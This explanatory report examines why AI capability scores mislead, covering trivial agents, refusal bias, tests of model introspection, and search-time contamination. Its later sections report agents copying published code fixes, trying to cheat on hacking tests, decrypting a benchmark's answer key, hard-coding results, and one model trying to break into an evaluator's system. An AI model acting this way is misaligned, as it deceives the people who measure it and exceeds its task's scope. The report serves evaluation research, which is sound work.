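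The credit came from tasks that are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the booking, see that the rules forbid a refund and refuse. The grader checks whether the database is in the right final state, which here means unchanged, and sometimes whether the reply contains certain text. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it can pass. In the retail part of τ-bench, where fewer tasks were impossible, the do-nothing agent passed 6 per cent of tasks.

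Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that output all the data it could. It passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail ones, because a few tasks required only that a short piece of text appear somewhere in the reply. On WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, the grader accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

Their checklist for test developers includes reporting the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. The published results for two of the tests, OSWorld and KernelBench, included no such score. Obtaining this score takes almost no effort, and it exposes this kind of flaw before anyone compares real agents.

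It is better to score the possible and impossible tasks separately than to subtract the trivial agent's score from everyone else's, which would leave the GPT-4o agent with minus 3 per cent. A working agent can lose marks that the trivial agent gets, by changing a booking that it should have left alone. Suppose that 38 of 100 tasks are impossible, and an agent completes 25 of the other 62 but correctly leaves the database alone in only ten of the 38. Its total is 35, below the 38 of an agent that does nothing. With separate scores, the working agent gets 40 per cent on the possible tasks and 26 per cent on the impossible ones, while the agent that does nothing gets zero and 100 per cent. On the impossible tasks, the grader should also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing.

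### Refusals

A model that often replies "I cannot do that" scores well on items where refusing is correct and badly on the rest. If a model begins to refuse a larger share of dangerous requests, signal detection theory can show whether it has become better at recognising them or just more inclined to refuse.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to 13 models. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The average *c* was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. The effect on *d*′ was smaller and less consistent. More precise instructions also made models refuse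 more, but didn't reliably make them better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

At a *d*′ of 2.4, close to the averages they report, that change in *c* would lower the refusal rate from about 82 to 74 per cent for unsafe requests and from about 7 to 4 per cent for safe ones. There is much less evidence for the newest models, since Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. Comparing *c* between models with very different sensitivity can also mislead. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models choose to act, *c* divided by *d*′ matched another measure of the models' thresholds much better than *c* alone did.

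In a capability test, a refusal can hide an ability. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about dangerous viruses, refuses 40, and answers 48 of the other 60 correctly. If the grader counts refusals as wrong, the score is 48 per cent. If the grader leaves them out, it is 80 per cent, but the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. The test establishes only that the model could have answered between 48 and 88 of the questions correctly. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately lets readers see that range.

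Other replies need their own categories. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that safety tests often count a clarifying question as a refusal, although a model that asks what the user means may be ready to help. "I cannot do that" is also ambiguous, because a model may say it when it lacks the ability, when its training discourages the task, or out of habit even though it has a tool that would do the job. Reluctance to hand work to another model can also hide an ability.

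To narrow the range, an evaluator has to get answers to the refused questions. Changing the system prompt may not be enough, because in the calculation above, a model told to concentrate on answering would still refuse about three quarters of unsafe requests. Developers therefore sometimes test a variant they have trained to refuse less, often called a helpful-only model. The ordinary model's score is a better guide to what most users will get, but if the model's parameters are public, an attacker could train away the refusals too, so the helpful-only score is a better guide to what the attacker could get.

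Besides changing how often the model refuses, the extra training could damage its knowledge, or add to it if the training examples contain answers to dangerous questions. The evaluator can check for damage by giving the original model and the variant harmless questions of similar difficulty, which neither should refuse. If the variant does worse on these, its score on the dangerous questions probably understates the original model's knowledge.

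## Does a model know its own state or read its own output?

A model that replies "I don't know" may be doing so out of habit, or it may have detected that it lacks the answer. If models can detect this, evaluators could learn something by asking them how sure they are. Psychologists call monitoring and controlling one's own thinking metacognition. Since the 1990s, they have looked for it in animals, which can't describe their thoughts, by letting them decline a test.

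### Declining a hard trial

*Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment that started this work. A dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if the pitch was 2,100 hertz and another if it was between 1,200 and 2,099 hertz. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easier one. The dolphin pressed the third paddle most often for tones about 14 hertz below 2,100, where it could hardly tell the two cases apart.

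The dolphin swam quickly to the paddles when the tone was easy, but slowed down and wavered when it was hard. It wavered most on the tones it tended to decline. It could therefore have learned to press the third paddle whenever it had been wavering, without detecting anything about its own mind.

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, sorts the possible explanations into four classes:

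| Explanation | How it would work for the dolphin | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cues | Tones just below 2,100 hertz have often ended in an error, so it avoids those tones | Change the stimuli and see whether the animal immediately declines the new hard ones |
| The animal's own behaviour | It declines when it has been hesitating | Offer the choice before the animal sees the test |
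| Response competition | Neither main paddle attracts it strongly, so it ends up at the third | Offer the choice before or after the test, never at the same time |
| Introspection | It detects its own uncertainty | Researchers infer this only when the other three fail |

All four explanations fit the dolphin's results. Hampton calls every mechanism except introspection public, because none of them depends on anything that only the animal can detect. Suppose a friend asks a psychologist whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. She can say yes based on her expertise, and the friend could have predicted that just as well. But if a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to try to recall it. Only she can tell whether she has succeeded, so she has privileged access to her own state.

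### Monkeys that chose before the test

Hampton's 2001 experiment rules out most of the public explanations. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test they had not yet seen. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining always earned a less desirable one. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take. When Hampton showed no picture at the start, they overwhelmingly declined.

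The pictures changed every day, so the monkeys couldn't have learned which ones to avoid. Since the test was not yet on the screen, they had nothing to hesitate over and no competing answer to give. Hampton allows one other explanation, that a monkey might be attentive on some trials and inattentive on others, and distinguish the two by its posture or general arousal. It could then decline the test because of how its body felt, somewhat as Blough's pigeons chose a key according to what they had just been doing. To explain the trials without a picture, this account must also assume that seeing a picture triggers the attentive state.

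Offering the choice after the answer gives weaker evidence. In an experiment by Kornell and colleagues, monkeys bet tokens on an answer they had just given, before learning whether it was right. They bet more after correct answers, and kept doing so when the task changed. But slow answers were more often wrong and more often followed by small bets, so the monkeys could have based their bets on how long they took to answer.

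*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) tested this possibility in another wagering task. Normally the monkeys' wagers did not follow their response times. When the experimenters disrupted an area at the front of the brain, the wagers became less accurate and began to follow response times. The monkeys may have used their own behaviour as a cue once they could no longer use an internal signal. This is much better evidence than a correlation alone because the experimenters changed the brain directly and observed the effect on the wagers.

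Other researchers have studied whether animals look for information when they need it. An experimenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while a rhesus monkey watched and sometimes out of its view. The monkey could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Monkeys usually looked if they had not seen the food being hidden and chose immediately if they had.

Hampton pointed out that response competition could explain this, because a monkey that knows where the food is may reach for it before looking. Posture could also explain it. A monkey that saw the hiding might keep leaning towards the right tube, as Hunter's dogs kept pointing at the right entrance. If so, moving an informed monkey out of position should make it search again, whereas a monkey that monitors its memory should still choose without looking. *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance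 in rhesus monkeys* (Basile, Schroeder and colleagues, 2014) tested the rival accounts and found no evidence for six of them, including postural mediation. The results supported the seventh, that the monkeys monitor their memory.

By 2019 Hampton had concluded that some metacognition in monkeys appears to be introspective, while the evidence for pigeons, dogs and capuchin monkeys remained weaker (*Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*). *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) is more cautious. It reports a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the results, but finds that no test design it reviews entirely excludes other explanations.

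An animal can also use private and public signals together. Hampton describes monkeys that were more confident when pictures had high contrast, although contrast didn't affect their accuracy. Relying on surface cues therefore doesn't rule out introspection, and a subject that does introspect may still have unreliable confidence.

### A hesitant answer is also a cue

Suppose a model writes, "Tungsten is 74, I think, though it might be 73. Carbon is 6, so the sum is 80." An evaluator then asks how confident it is, and it answers 60 per cent. The model may have detected that its recall of tungsten's atomic number was weak, or it may have read the words "I think" and "might" in its own reply, which is now part of its input. In the second case, anyone with the transcript could make the same estimate.

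This is Hampton's behavioural explanation, with written hesitation in place of wavering. The words in a transcript are fully public, but *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (2021) points out that an animal's wavering is partly private, because the animal also feels the movements that observers see.

Running the same model on the same text reproduces the same internal activations, so someone with a copy of the model could recover everything it computed. For language models, privileged access therefore has to mean access to something that an observer could not work out from the text without running or inspecting that particular model.

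An evaluator can test whether a model reads its confidence from its own output by editing the reply. If replacing "I think, though it might be 73" with "without any doubt" raises the stated confidence from 60 to 95 per cent, the wording affects the model's report. The evaluator can also give the original transcript to a different model. If that model predicts equally well whether the answer is right, the first model's confidence is no evidence of privileged access to its own state. The cleanest approach is to ask for confidence before the model has written anything, just as Hampton's monkeys chose before the test.

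*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, counts a model's report as introspective only if the internal state it describes influences the report from inside the model, without passing through text the model has already sampled. A report doesn't qualify if the model writes something strange, reads it and then reports a strange thought.

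Lindsey tested models with concept injection. The experimenter finds a pattern of activations that represents a concept and adds it to the model's activations while the model processes an unrelated prompt. In the prompt, the experimenter explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and that only some trials contain an injection, then asks what the model detects. The concept appears nowhere in the text.

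Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting, and false alarms were rare. In the successful trials, it reported an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The experiment therefore seems to rule out the possibility that the model only reads its own output. The injection may have left a detectable trace on more than 20 per cent of trials, because a low hit rate with few false alarms may reflect a high threshold for reporting an injection.

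### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal tests to avoid self-reports. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing about doubt and confidence, so it can convincingly describe its own thoughts whether or not it has access to them. Ackerman instead gave models games in which that access would help them win.

In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the team's score. The prompt includes results from an earlier round, which the model can use to judge the teammate's ability. Suppose the model and its teammate would each get half of the questions right, independently. If the model delegated at random, the team would be expected to score 50 per cent. If it delegated exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team would be expected to score 75 per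 cent.

Ackerman used 447 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Every model first answered the questions outside the game. In the game, a model with access to its own confidence should keep the questions it had answered correctly and delegate the rest.

But a model might do this by judging how hard a question looks, which an outsider could do too. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's subject and length, human difficulty ratings for the science questions, the type of answer, and the share of characters that weren't letters. For models that reveal their token probabilities, he added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

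The control works through a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together after removing what a third explains. With one control variable *z*, the formula is

*r*(*xy*·*z*) = (*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*) × *r*(*yz*)) / √[(1 − *r*(*xz*)²)(1 − *r*(*yz*)²)].

Suppose that getting a question right correlates at 0.4 with keeping it, and that each correlates at 0.5 with the question looking easy. The partial correlation, controlling for how easy the question looks, is (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.2, so half of the apparent self-knowledge came from that apparent ease.

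Many models still had a significant positive correlation after these controls, though few had one on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better, but the highest correlation for any model on any set was about 0.3. Whether the model had been right therefore accounted for at most about 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in its choices.

Correctness is a harsh standard, because a model may be confident and wrong. Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how widely a model's probabilities are spread over the possible answers. If the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the entropy in bits is

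*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is 2 bits when all four answers are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The partial correlation between entropy measured outside the game and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that the models have some internal signal related to their uncertainty, though it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

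A bias towards answering also lowered some scores. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two question sets in two formats and found a significant bias towards answering in every case but one, with GPT-5 the most biased. Some models tended not to delegate even when the teammate had answered everything correctly in the earlier round. If a model almost never delegates, its choices vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, so a model with a low score may still be able to detect uncertainty.

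The models also misused surface cues. Almost 30 per cent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the model was better at. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. Such cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

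Ackerman's ordinary game was open to response competition. The model could answer or delegate, and it may have answered simply because a strong answer had a higher probability than the delegation token. Ackerman therefore ran a variant in which the model produced only a token meaning "answer" or "delegate", and models could still succeed. Unless the model reasons in writing first, this variant also leaves it no written answer or hesitation of its own to read when it decides.

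### The Second Chance Game

The Delegate Game tests whether a model can tell that it knows something. In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, the model needs to work out what it would say. It sees a question it answered in the earlier test and is told that its answer was wrong, which may or may not be true. It then has to give a different answer without seeing the first one.

Models sometimes change an answer just because the prompt has changed. In the Delegate Game, nearly 30 per cent of the answers that models chose to give differed from their earlier ones. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version of the Second Chance Game, in which the message said that the response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. If *g* is the share of answers that change in the game and *b* the share that change in the neutral version, then

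normalised lift = (*g* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

A model that changes 20 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 per cent in the game scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Perfect self-prediction scores 1. The best models in Ackerman's tests changed only about half as many answers as they should have.

A model could also score above zero without predicting its own answer. It might choose at random, pick an option it considers implausible, or make its choices noisier. Random choice would leave it at chance on questions it had previously got wrong, but models with a significant lift beat chance on those questions. A model picking implausible options should not favour the option it had ranked second in the earlier test, but most models did. Added noise should raise the entropy of a model's answers, and entropy did rise in several models.

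The three models that passed all of these checks on both multiple-choice sets Ackerman analysed were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The models ranked differently in the Delegate Game, so detecting uncertainty and anticipating an answer may be separate abilities.

The results don't establish that these models first predicted their answer and then avoided it. The message that the answer was wrong might directly lower the probability of the leading option, so that the model chooses the runner-up. That would depend on the model's internal state, but no part of the model would have to represent the answer as its own. Models were also more likely to change an answer when they had been uncertain about it. A person should find an answer easier to avoid when they can foresee it clearly, so the models' behavior doesn't work like deliberate self-prediction in people.

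### What the input already gives away

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that experimenters have been too quick to infer introspection, and sets two conditions for a test of it. The test must require privileged access, so nobody should be able to pass it from the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

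They re-examined a test in which Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The experimenters calculated each sentence's label from the model's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. Success seemed to require access to the activations.

But a label that comes from activations may still be predictable from the sentence. In one version, the labels came from a probe that Ji-An and colleagues had trained to separate ethical from unethical actions, so a model could do well by judging whether the action was ethical. Singh and colleagues instead trained the probe on randomly shuffled ethical labels, so it measured a property of the activations with no obvious meaning. Models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

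In another version, the labels came from the main direction in which the activations varied. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input representations of the words, before any of the model's layers had processed them. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat the models.

They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of whether models can report a conflict between what they know and what they have just read. A model that knows Paris is the capital of France might read that it is Rome. The experimenters measured how strongly its activations favoured each city, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. This table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome":

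| Model and measurement | Model's own prediction | Classifier using only the two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, conflicting answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, conflicting answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier never saw the sentence that created the conflict. Something as simple as how common each name is may explain its success.

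These comparisons remove the evidence for privileged access but don't prove that the models lack it. A classifier can find information in the input that the model doesn't use. In the test with the two cities, the classifier also learned from half of a 900-item set, after balancing the groups, while the model got only 30 examples. Even a model with some access to its activations might fail to learn an arbitrary measurement from a few examples.

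The Delegate Game needs the same kind of control. Ackerman removed the effects of several features chosen in advance, but a classifier trained on the full text of the questions might find others that predict when a model will be right. If the correlation remained after that control too, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

### An injected thought or a strange prompt?

Lindsey's concept injection can't fail in this way, because the experimenter changes the model's activations but not its input. Singh and colleagues accept that it meets the condition of privileged access. They object that Lindsey compared injected trials only with normal ones, so a model could tell them apart by detecting that something was unusual, without detecting an injection as such.

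They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it. This makes the situation unusual without directly changing the activations. They used openly available models because the version of Claude that Lindsey had used was not available outside Anthropic.

When the only choices were injection and no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms. Both also reported injections on gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither. Llama performed close to chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen strongly favoured the answer "neither". Gemma 3 27B also reproduced much of Lindsey's result but failed when given three choices.

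Llama and Qwen tended to give different answers, so part of this failure may come from each model's default response. The failure still undermines the claim that they can recognise an injection.

### What defenders of introspection can reply

Defenders can answer that the gaslight test demands more than introspection. A prompt about an obsession with the sea also changes the model's activations, presumably by making the sea more active in them. A model that reports an unusual thought about the sea would then be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. People can notice a tune in their heads without knowing what brought it there. Singh and colleagues concede the general point that a genuine monitor could represent what is in its states without knowing where it came from.

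This is a good reply to the gaslight result, but the model may still detect only that something is odd. Naming the concept seems to require more, but the injection could supply the name directly once the model has said that it detects a thought, because an injection that represents the sea also makes the model more likely to write "sea", whatever the question. Singh and colleagues also cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models can detect an injection without being able to identify its content.

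Whether such detection counts as introspection depends on the definition. One of the introspective mechanisms Hampton proposes for monkeys is a "memory flag", which indicates that a memory is present but gives no access to its content. A model that detected an anomaly in its activations without identifying it might have something similar. Singh and colleagues require more, pointing out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The program's reports would be accurate and based on privileged access, but few people would call this introspection.

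Defenders can also point to an experiment by Binder and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, in which a specially trained model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. This is good evidence of privileged access. It is weaker evidence of introspection in the stricter sense, because the model might make its prediction by running the same computation that would produce the behaviour. The result also doesn't show that models without this training can do the same.

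### A test that could decide

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model reads its output or detects its state could take an answer that the model normally gives correctly, such as tungsten's atomic number, and weaken its recall by changing its activations. The text would stay the same, and the model would have to rate its confidence in a single token before writing anything else. The rival accounts predict different results:

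| Change | The model only reads text | The model detects anything unusual | The model monitors this particular recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken its recall of tungsten | Confidence stays the same | Confidence falls for tungsten and for unrelated facts | Confidence falls for tungsten only |
| Make an equally large change that leaves recall intact | Confidence stays the same | Confidence falls for all facts | Confidence stays the same |

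The evaluator should also compare the model's ratings with the best predictions an outsider can make from the same text. Song and colleagues, whose standard Singh and colleagues discuss, require a model's reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This requirement prevents an experimenter from favoring the model by comparing it with a weak outsider.

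Even the results in the right-hand column would not establish second-order computation, because weaker recall might lower the confidence rating directly. To settle this, researchers would have to find a separate part of the model that represents how good the recall is. Disabling that part should make the confidence ratings worse while leaving the answers as accurate as before. The monkey experiment that disrupted the front of the brain took a similar approach, which is easier in a language model because researchers with access can record and change every activation.

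For capability testing, privileged access matters more than second-order computation. If a model's confidence predicts its errors better than a capable outside model can from the question and transcript, an evaluator can use that confidence to find questions where the score is misleading. This works whether the model represents its own uncertainty or merely responds to it.

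## Did the agent solve the task or find the answer?

When a model searches the web for the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it may find a periodic table, but it may also find a page that lists the test's questions with their answers. The model could then copy the answer, 80, from that page.

An agent can get an answer from a tool in three ways:

- It uses the tool as the tester intended, for example to look up the two atomic numbers. Whether the score should credit this depends on what the test is for.
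- It uses the tool for an ordinary reason and happens to come across the answer. The score is then too high, and the tester has to fix the test.
- It goes looking for the answer. The tester has to fix the test in this case too, but the transcript is also evidence of what the agent does when a shortcut is available.

It can be hard to tell from a transcript whether an agent was looking for the answer or came across it, because both can start with the same search.

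### Answers that turn up in a search

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 questions written by experts). They define search-time contamination as a search returning clues that come from the test itself. To detect it, they checked whether an agent's sources included a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

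The agents retrieved a copy of the test on about 3.4 per cent of HLE questions, 2 to 4 per cent of GPQA questions and 1 per cent of SimpleQA questions. In one transcript, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the test, and gave that one instead.

On HLE, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 per cent. (The abstract of a later workshop version of *Search-Time Data Contamination* still reports a drop but no longer gives its size.)

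A 15-point drop on 3.4 per cent of the questions lowers the overall HLE score by only about half a point. That could reverse the order of two closely matched models, but it can't explain why web search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score. The rest of the gain must come from useful research or from leaks elsewhere. Han and colleagues suspect that other sites contribute, because scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when they limited searches to pages older than the test.

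Contamination can be much more common on older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the agent Tongyi DeepResearch came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. On 100 questions from another medical exam, Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer 60 per cent of the time. But it scored 99 per cent with web search and 97 per cent without, so it hardly needed those pages.

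Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4 per cent, with the largest effect on a set of 149 HLE questions. That figure appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score, 24.8 per cent, and its score of 20.8 per cent on questions where no search result pointed to a site likely to host test material. The agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, so finding answers can't have added more than two points. The rest of the gap may exist only because the two groups of questions differed in difficulty.

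### A repository that contained its own repair

In SWE-bench, an agent must repair a real fault in the code of an open-source project. The project's programmers have already repaired each fault, so the solutions are public. Some copies of the test also contained these solutions. The agent should get the code as it stood before the repair, but in these copies the repository's history of changes continued past that point, so an agent that read the history could find the repair.

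In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own transcripts for cases where agents had looked up the answer. Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later changes to the code, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. CAISI had also given agents internet access so that they could install required software. On two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code in which the bug was already fixed.

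Some newer models retrieve repairs far more often. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, used an AI auditor to read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on a related test, SWE-bench Pro. In 57 per cent of them, the agent found the published repair on the web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9 per cent, it took the repair from the repository's history. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later history from the test, but Cursor used older copies.

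An ordinary step can lead an agent to look for the answer. In one run, an agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019, but the test machine had a newer version of the program and the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and began to look for the fix.

Jain then removed the history and blocked the web, except for sites that supply software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the change reversed the order of the lower three models in this table:

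| Model | Usual conditions | History removed, web restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

An agent that copies a repair may still be able to produce one itself. According to the auditor, Opus 4.8 used a retrieved repair in 63 per cent of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55 of every 100 tasks. When Jain blocked access to the sources, the model solved only 14 fewer tasks per 100. If the restrictions didn't affect the other tasks, the model could solve roughly three quarters of those 55 by itself.

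Some of the drop may come from losing documentation that a programmer would normally consult. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point on each test, which suggests this effect is small, although a newer model may make more use of documentation. Jain also found that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when instructed to keep working without stopping, so the size of the drop depends partly on the prompt.

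The problem extends beyond SWE-bench. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, found that all four agent benchmarks it used exposed solutions to some degree, through leaked history or web search.

### Agents that go looking

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. In each, the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Contestants have published solutions to many of the challenges. CAISI found that GPT-5 had used a published solution in three successful runs and o3 in one. The agents were clearly looking for the answer, but CAISI acknowledged that it had not told them this was against the rules.

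The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a run as cheating only if the agent breaks a stated rule or goes outside the scope of the task. Even so, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

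AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, but Jain found much larger score drops for newer Claude models than for an older one. These results are compatible because AISI counted attempts, while Jain measured how much the score depended on successful attempts. CAISI found that attempts were far more common than successes. For example, every model in its Cybench records tried at least once to guess a flag, and none succeeded.

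An agent may also recognise the test it is taking. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI incident database entry, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web-research test BrowseComp while taking it and decrypted the answer key. Han and colleagues had warned in 2025 that simple encryption might not keep answers from more capable agents.

### When the environment causes the failure

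Tools can also make a score too low. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour.

In roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a browser that crashed, a missing file or software it couldn't load. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure. On two of the benchmarks, even successful runs almost always included a failed tool call. To find out how many failures the environment caused, a tester would have to rerun the same tasks without the obstacles.

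Instructions can also distort results. AssistantBench, a test of web research, required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold required them to return an answer anyway and record separately that they had not succeeded. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. The test also prohibited guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had found enough evidence.

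The transcripts also showed that agents sometimes succeeded without solving the task. In eight AssistantBench runs, agents found the official answer online. On two other tests, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs instead of calculating them. One scaffold for τ-bench, the customer-service test, included real test items among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

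A faulty grader can hide ability even when the tools work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped relying on a version of SWE-bench it had helped create. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6 per cent of the total, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. It recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, the test on which Jain found agents copying published fixes.

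A broken task can also lead a model to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model persisted and tried to get into AISI's evaluation system from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

### Taking tools away

To measure how much a tool contributes, a tester can remove it and see how far the score falls. Researchers call this ablation. Removing one tool at a time can hide the importance of tools that substitute for each other. Suppose an agent can find atomic numbers either on the web or in a chemistry package on its own machine. These scores are invented:

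| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| Web and package | 80% |
| Web only | 75% |
| Package only | 70% |
| Neither | 40% |

Removing both the package and the web lowers the score by 40 points, while removing only the package lowers it by 5 and removing only the web lowers it by 10. Testing each removal separately would therefore make both seem unimportant. A tester has to try every combination of tools to find such effects, and with *k* tools there are 2ᵏ combinations.

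Ablation can also exaggerate a tool's importance, because removing the tool may take away more than the tester intended. When CAISI reviewed what its agents did online, it found that they most often used the web to install software. If an agent fails without web access because it can't install a package, the tester may wrongly conclude that it had been using the web to look up answers.

The result may not hold with a different scaffold either. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, Claude models browsed the web better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another. Removing a tool from only one of these scaffolds might make one company's models look more dependent on it than they are.

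### Blocking or freezing the web

A tester can keep the browser but restrict what it reaches. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in hacking tests it allows only software installation and approved sites. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives the agent no public network access in 56 tasks. Some tasks also use altered versions of published tests, so an agent can't pass by repeating memorised results.

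Blocking known sites leaves other copies of the answers available. Test developers often include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps AI companies keep the test out of their training data. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed, which a filter that looks for it would miss. Allowing only approved sites is safer, but it can understate an agent's ability if the list leaves out a page that someone doing the real job would use.

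Blocking web access doesn't remove shortcuts inside the test environment. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes agents that worked on SWE-bench tasks without internet access, yet the logs still recorded attempts to interfere with the environment.

A frozen web is a fixed collection of pages that every agent searches. It makes comparisons fairer, because a page can't appear or disappear between two runs. Wang and colleagues recommend an isolated collection of this kind. But a frozen collection may lack pages that a good search strategy would have found, and it preserves any leak the pages already contained.

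Even a carefully chosen collection of sources can contain the answers. The agent Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on 100 medical exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78 per cent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

Restricting the agent to web pages from before the test's release should exclude copies of the test, but it doesn't help if the question writers took their answers from older pages. Perplexity's date filter also relies on page metadata that is sometimes missing, so newer pages may get through.

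### Replaying recorded results

A tester can also record what each tool returned in one run and supply the same results in later runs. Two models that make the same search then see the same pages, and a website outage can't lower only one model's score.

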